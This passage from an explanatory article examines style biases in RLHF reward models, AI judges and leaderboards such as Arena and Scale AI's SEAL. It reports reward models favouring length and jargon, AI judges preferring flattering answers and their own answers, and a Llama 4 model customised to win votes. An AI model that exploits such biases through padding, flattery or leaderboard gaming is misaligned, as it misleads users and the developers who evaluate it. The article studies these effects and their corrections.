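The rewriting does not isolate each feature perfectly. In the paper's example for length, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one also mentions jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day. A rater who chose the long answer might have wanted that information, not the extra words.

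### What raters like and what reward models exaggerate

The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people preferred it about as often. A developer may still want fewer lists, but these reward models mostly reproduced a preference that people already had.

The reward models favored longer versions and versions with more jargon much more often than people did. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. If the reward models' choices about jargon had been unrelated to people's, the two would have disagreed on about 48% of pairs. They actually disagreed on more than 50%, so the scores did not predict people's preferences on these pairs.

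The jargon result suggests how such errors arise. In the Skywork comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon may have been more common in answers by stronger models, or in answers to technical questions where the terms were useful. When the researchers added jargon to an answer without changing its message, people mostly disliked the jargon. The reward models had apparently learned to associate jargon with preferred answers, and scored answers higher for it even when it didn't improve them.

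Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with preferences. In the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models, so on average people leaned slightly against these features while the reward models leaned towards them. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but that compares only the sizes of the correlations, not their signs.

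The correlation with people's choices was about the same in the original Skywork comparisons as in the rewritten pairs for length, vagueness and flattery. In the rewritten pairs, it was higher for structure and lower for jargon. Overall, the labels alone don't explain how strongly the reward models favoured these features. The models may also have inherited preferences from their base models, as they seem to have done with common words.

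Some of the 39.4% reflects disagreement among people. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that produced a majority, compared with 57% for vagueness. Most of the length verdicts would have changed if one person had voted the other way. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They knew what they were testing, which may have made them quicker to notice and reject vague answers.

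The problem persisted when an AI judge replaced the reward model. Three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often than that.

### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They started from pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, then had GPT-4o add that feature to the answer the raters had rejected. They kept the original winner as the preferred answer in each new pair. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs should make a reward model less likely to score an answer higher for having the feature.

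The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in disagreement.

| Feature | How often reward models favoured it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

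Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a standard benchmark for reward models hardly changed. The improvement is clear for vagueness and jargon, but the intervals for the other three features include zero. The intervals are probably wider than necessary, because the calculation treats the results before and after correction as independent samples even though they come from the same pairs.

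Disagreement probably rose for structure and flattery because the reward models already chose structured answers as often as people did and flattering ones less often, so penalising these features moved the models away from people's preferences. A developer should therefore measure the gap between raters and the reward model before trying to close it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also combined the added pairs for length, jargon and vagueness. The resulting reward models favoured longer answers 45.2% of the time, still well above the 33.7% for people, and jargon just over 23% of the time, close to the human rate of 20.9%. They didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so it is unknown how much its answers would improve.

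### Giving less weight to doubtful choices

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose keeping the original pairs but trusting some of them less. They add a number called rationality to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−rationality × (score of A − score of B)))

With a rationality of 1, this is the ordinary formula. With a rationality of 0, the rater chooses at random whatever the scores are. Developers normally use one value for every choice. Horter and colleagues instead ask an AI judge how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected the rater's choice, and then set

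rationality = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (threshold − probability of bias)))

The threshold is the probability of bias at which rationality falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With a threshold of 0.5 and a k of 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias has a rationality of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability has a rationality of 0.05.

Suppose three raters choose a wrong answer and one chooses the right answer. If the two answers start with equal scores, each choice shifts the scores in proportion to its rationality. The three choices of the wrong answer have a combined weight of 0.15, and the single choice of the right answer has a weight of 0.95, so training raises the right answer's score even though most raters chose the wrong one.

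Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions about well-known reasoning errors. One of these is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. That can't be correct, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated all the raters, who picked the biased answer three times out of four.

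On the larger of two datasets, a language model gave the right answer 42.4% of the time before any of this training. Training it in the usual way lowered this to 1.8%, while training with adjusted rationality raised it to 67.6%. Giving every choice the same lower rationality did not help, which makes sense because it leaves the three-to-one majority in place.

The gains depended on how accurately the AI judge detected each type of bias. The method improved results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types on which the judge was barely better than guessing. This suggests the trained model was largely learning the judge's assessments of which answers were right. That is useful when the judge is reliable, but the experiment did not test preferences about length, format or flattery, where there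 may be no right answer to detect.

### Who decides that a preference is mistaken

Both corrections assume that some of the raters' choices should count for less. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly said risks paternalism. If a rater likes long answers, a developer who corrects for length may be replacing her taste with the developer's own.

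They reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people reason badly. This is convincing for the Linda problem, because most raters who understood the explanation would presumably withdraw their answer and accept the correction. It is much less convincing for lists. No comparable argument shows that a rater who likes lists is making a mistake, and she may still like them after hearing every objection.

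Bharadwaj and colleagues use a different standard, which partly avoids the objection. They hold that a good reward model would favour each feature as often as people do when the rest of the answer stays the same. Such a model could favour jargon, but no more often than people do. By this standard, the corrections for vagueness and jargon were consistent with people's preferences, while the correction for structure went slightly against them.

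But this standard can't identify mistakes that most people share. If raters believe flattering answers because they are pleasant to read, a reward model that matches the raters will repeat their mistake. Letting raters check the facts and choose again would expose such mistakes. If they still preferred the flattering answer, the developer would have to decide whether the product should be friendly in this way.

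### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Leaderboards have the same problem, since each vote reflects both what an answer says and how it presents it. In August 2024 Arena's operators added style to their ranking formula. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, they kept a score for each model and added terms for the differences in length, headers, bold text and lists. With only length and lists, the formula is

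P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B + a × length difference + b × list difference)))

Each difference is relative. For length it is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so 20 extra tokens count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones. The computer estimates the weights a and b from the votes at the same time as the models' scores.

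Suppose model W writes 600 tokens and six list items per answer, and model C writes 200 tokens and two items. The relative difference is 0.5 for both length and list items. The weights estimated from votes involving many models are 0.6 for length and 0.2 for lists, so style gives W an advantage of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. W wins 55% of its comparisons with C, which corresponds to a total gap of 0.2.

score of W − score of C = 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2

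The ordinary ranking puts W first, but the adjusted ranking puts C first and predicts that C would beat W 55% of the time if the two had the same length and number of list items.

In the 2024 data, after the operators put the features on a common scale, length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text each had a weight between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit on that scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the time. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points on the leaderboard, more than the 26 that separated first place from eighteenth in August 2026. When the operators left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

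The adjustment moved GPT-4o mini from sixth to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, and the top-ranked model stayed first.

### Later measurements

Later leaderboards show that the preference for length has persisted. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons that users make during ordinary conversations with a chatbot. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the two sides of the screen were equivalent apart from answer length, the remaining 13% were ties.

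Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate waiting with more careful thought, which would resemble the way people associate effort with quality. The company had hidden the models' names, but users could still see how long each took. The slower models may also have given better answers.

Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. The formatting adjustment alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI noticed that o3 often returned answers without formatting such as headings and bold text, so it may have lost votes because of how its answers looked.

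In 2025 Arena extended its own adjustment to emojis and emotional tone. A language model classified the tone of each chatbot's replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, possibly because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. Preferences for tone therefore depend on the request, and a single weight for all conversations will miss some of that variation.

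Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama model had caused a dispute that April. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Adjusting for tone reduces the reward for this kind of customisation, but a developer could still tune a model for a feature the formula leaves out.

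Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two more terms that the site added in May 2026. Arena had begun turning 10% of its direct chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

The second effect might come from familiarity, since visitors had just been reading that company's style. But they may have chosen that company's model because it suited them, or a related model may continue the conversation better. Arena's correction removes the advantage from the ranking without establishing its cause. If the related model does continue the conversation better, the correction also removes part of a real difference in quality.

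### When length carries information

The adjustment in the example took 0.3 away from W for the length of its answers. That is fair if voters liked length for its own sake, but W's answers may have been longer because they included side effects, exceptions or a worked solution. LMSYS gives the similar example of a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning question, which can make an answer both longer and better. The weight on length then includes some of the value of the explanation, and subtracting it penalises the model for explaining.

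Suppose 0.2 of W's 0.3 advantage came from useful content and 0.1 from raters' taste for long answers. Subtracting 0.1 for length and 0.1 for lists from the 0.2 gap between the models would then leave a tie. If all 0.3 came from useful content, only the 0.1 for lists should be subtracted, and W should stay ahead by 0.1. We can't tell from the votes alone which calculation is correct, because the answers with more useful content were also longer.

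Adjusting for loading time raises the same difficulty. It moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh on Scale AI's leaderboard. That correction was right if users were only impressed by the wait, but if the extra time improved the answers, the model lost credit for the improvement. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped with harder prompts, although these were too uncommon to change the overall result much.

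Search tools add links to sources, which are another visible feature. To get good evidence from a link, a voter has to open it and find that it supports the answer; counting the links is not enough. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it left its main search ranking unadjusted for style while it investigated. Researchers could test the effect of the links themselves by replacing some with irrelevant ones, keeping the number and appearance the same, and checking whether voters notice.

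An adjusted ranking estimates which model people would prefer if both wrote in a similar style, but someone who uses W will still get W's long answers. The ordinary ranking is more relevant if she wants to know which answers people like. The adjusted one may be a better guide to which model can give the better answer, as long as the extra length was mostly padding. Arena publishes both rankings for text, images, search and documents, so readers can see which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

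### AI judges and their own answers

AI judges can favour a style because it resembles their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, including its own, with the models' names hidden and the order randomised.

A model that ranks its own answer first may simply have written the best one. The researchers therefore compared its ranking with the other judges' rankings of the same answer:

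self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own judge

Self-preference is the number of places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. For example, it is 2 if the judge ranks its answer second and the others rank it fourth on average. Every judge favoured its own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average stayed about the same, at 1.26, when the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only for an overall ranking.

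Hiding the names did not reduce self-preference. On 200 questions that the judges ranked both ways, it was 1.24 with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The cause must therefore lie mainly in the answers, although other AI judges have responded strongly to labels attributing a text to a human or an AI. The judges may have favoured their own style, found their own wording more predictable, or agreed with the medical priorities behind their own answers.

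Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers also depends on whether one looks at its scores or its rankings. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that Terra was biased against itself. Both results are possible because Terra could score every answer strictly and still prefer its own.

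Length mattered about as much as authorship. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher, after they accounted for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list. But completeness was one of the scoring criteria, and a longer medical answer may well be more complete.

Because of self-preference, judges disagree in a predictable direction, but this doesn't establish which judge is right about an answer, and the doctors' own review was still incomplete. A developer can reduce the effect of self-preference by using judges from several companies and excluding each judge's ratings of its own company's models. This wouldn't remove any bias the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

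### What each design controls

No single design controls everything that can influence a rater or an AI judge.

| Design | What it controls or measures | What can still affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison | Removes the stated author | Recognisable style, loading time, an AI judge's taste for its own writing |
| Reversed labels | Separates the effect of the label from that of the text | Associations that the text itself prompts |
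| Random order | Stops position from favouring one model overall | Position effects in individual choices |
| Repeated items | Measures how consistent each rater is | Consistent preferences for irrelevant features |
| Rewriting one feature | Measures the effect of that feature | Accidental changes to the content |
| Style adjustment | Estimates a ranking for answers of similar style | Useful content that goes with the style |

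Repeated items reveal a habit of always picking the answer on the left only if the answers swap sides the second time.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would combine several of these designs. An editor could prepare a short answer, a longer version with extra information, and an equally long version padded with repetition. Voters would compare them without names and in random order, and would see some pairs again later with the sides swapped. If voters preferred the padded version to the short one, they would be rewarding length alone. If they preferred only the informative version to the short one, adjusting a leaderboard for length would remove credit for information they wanted.
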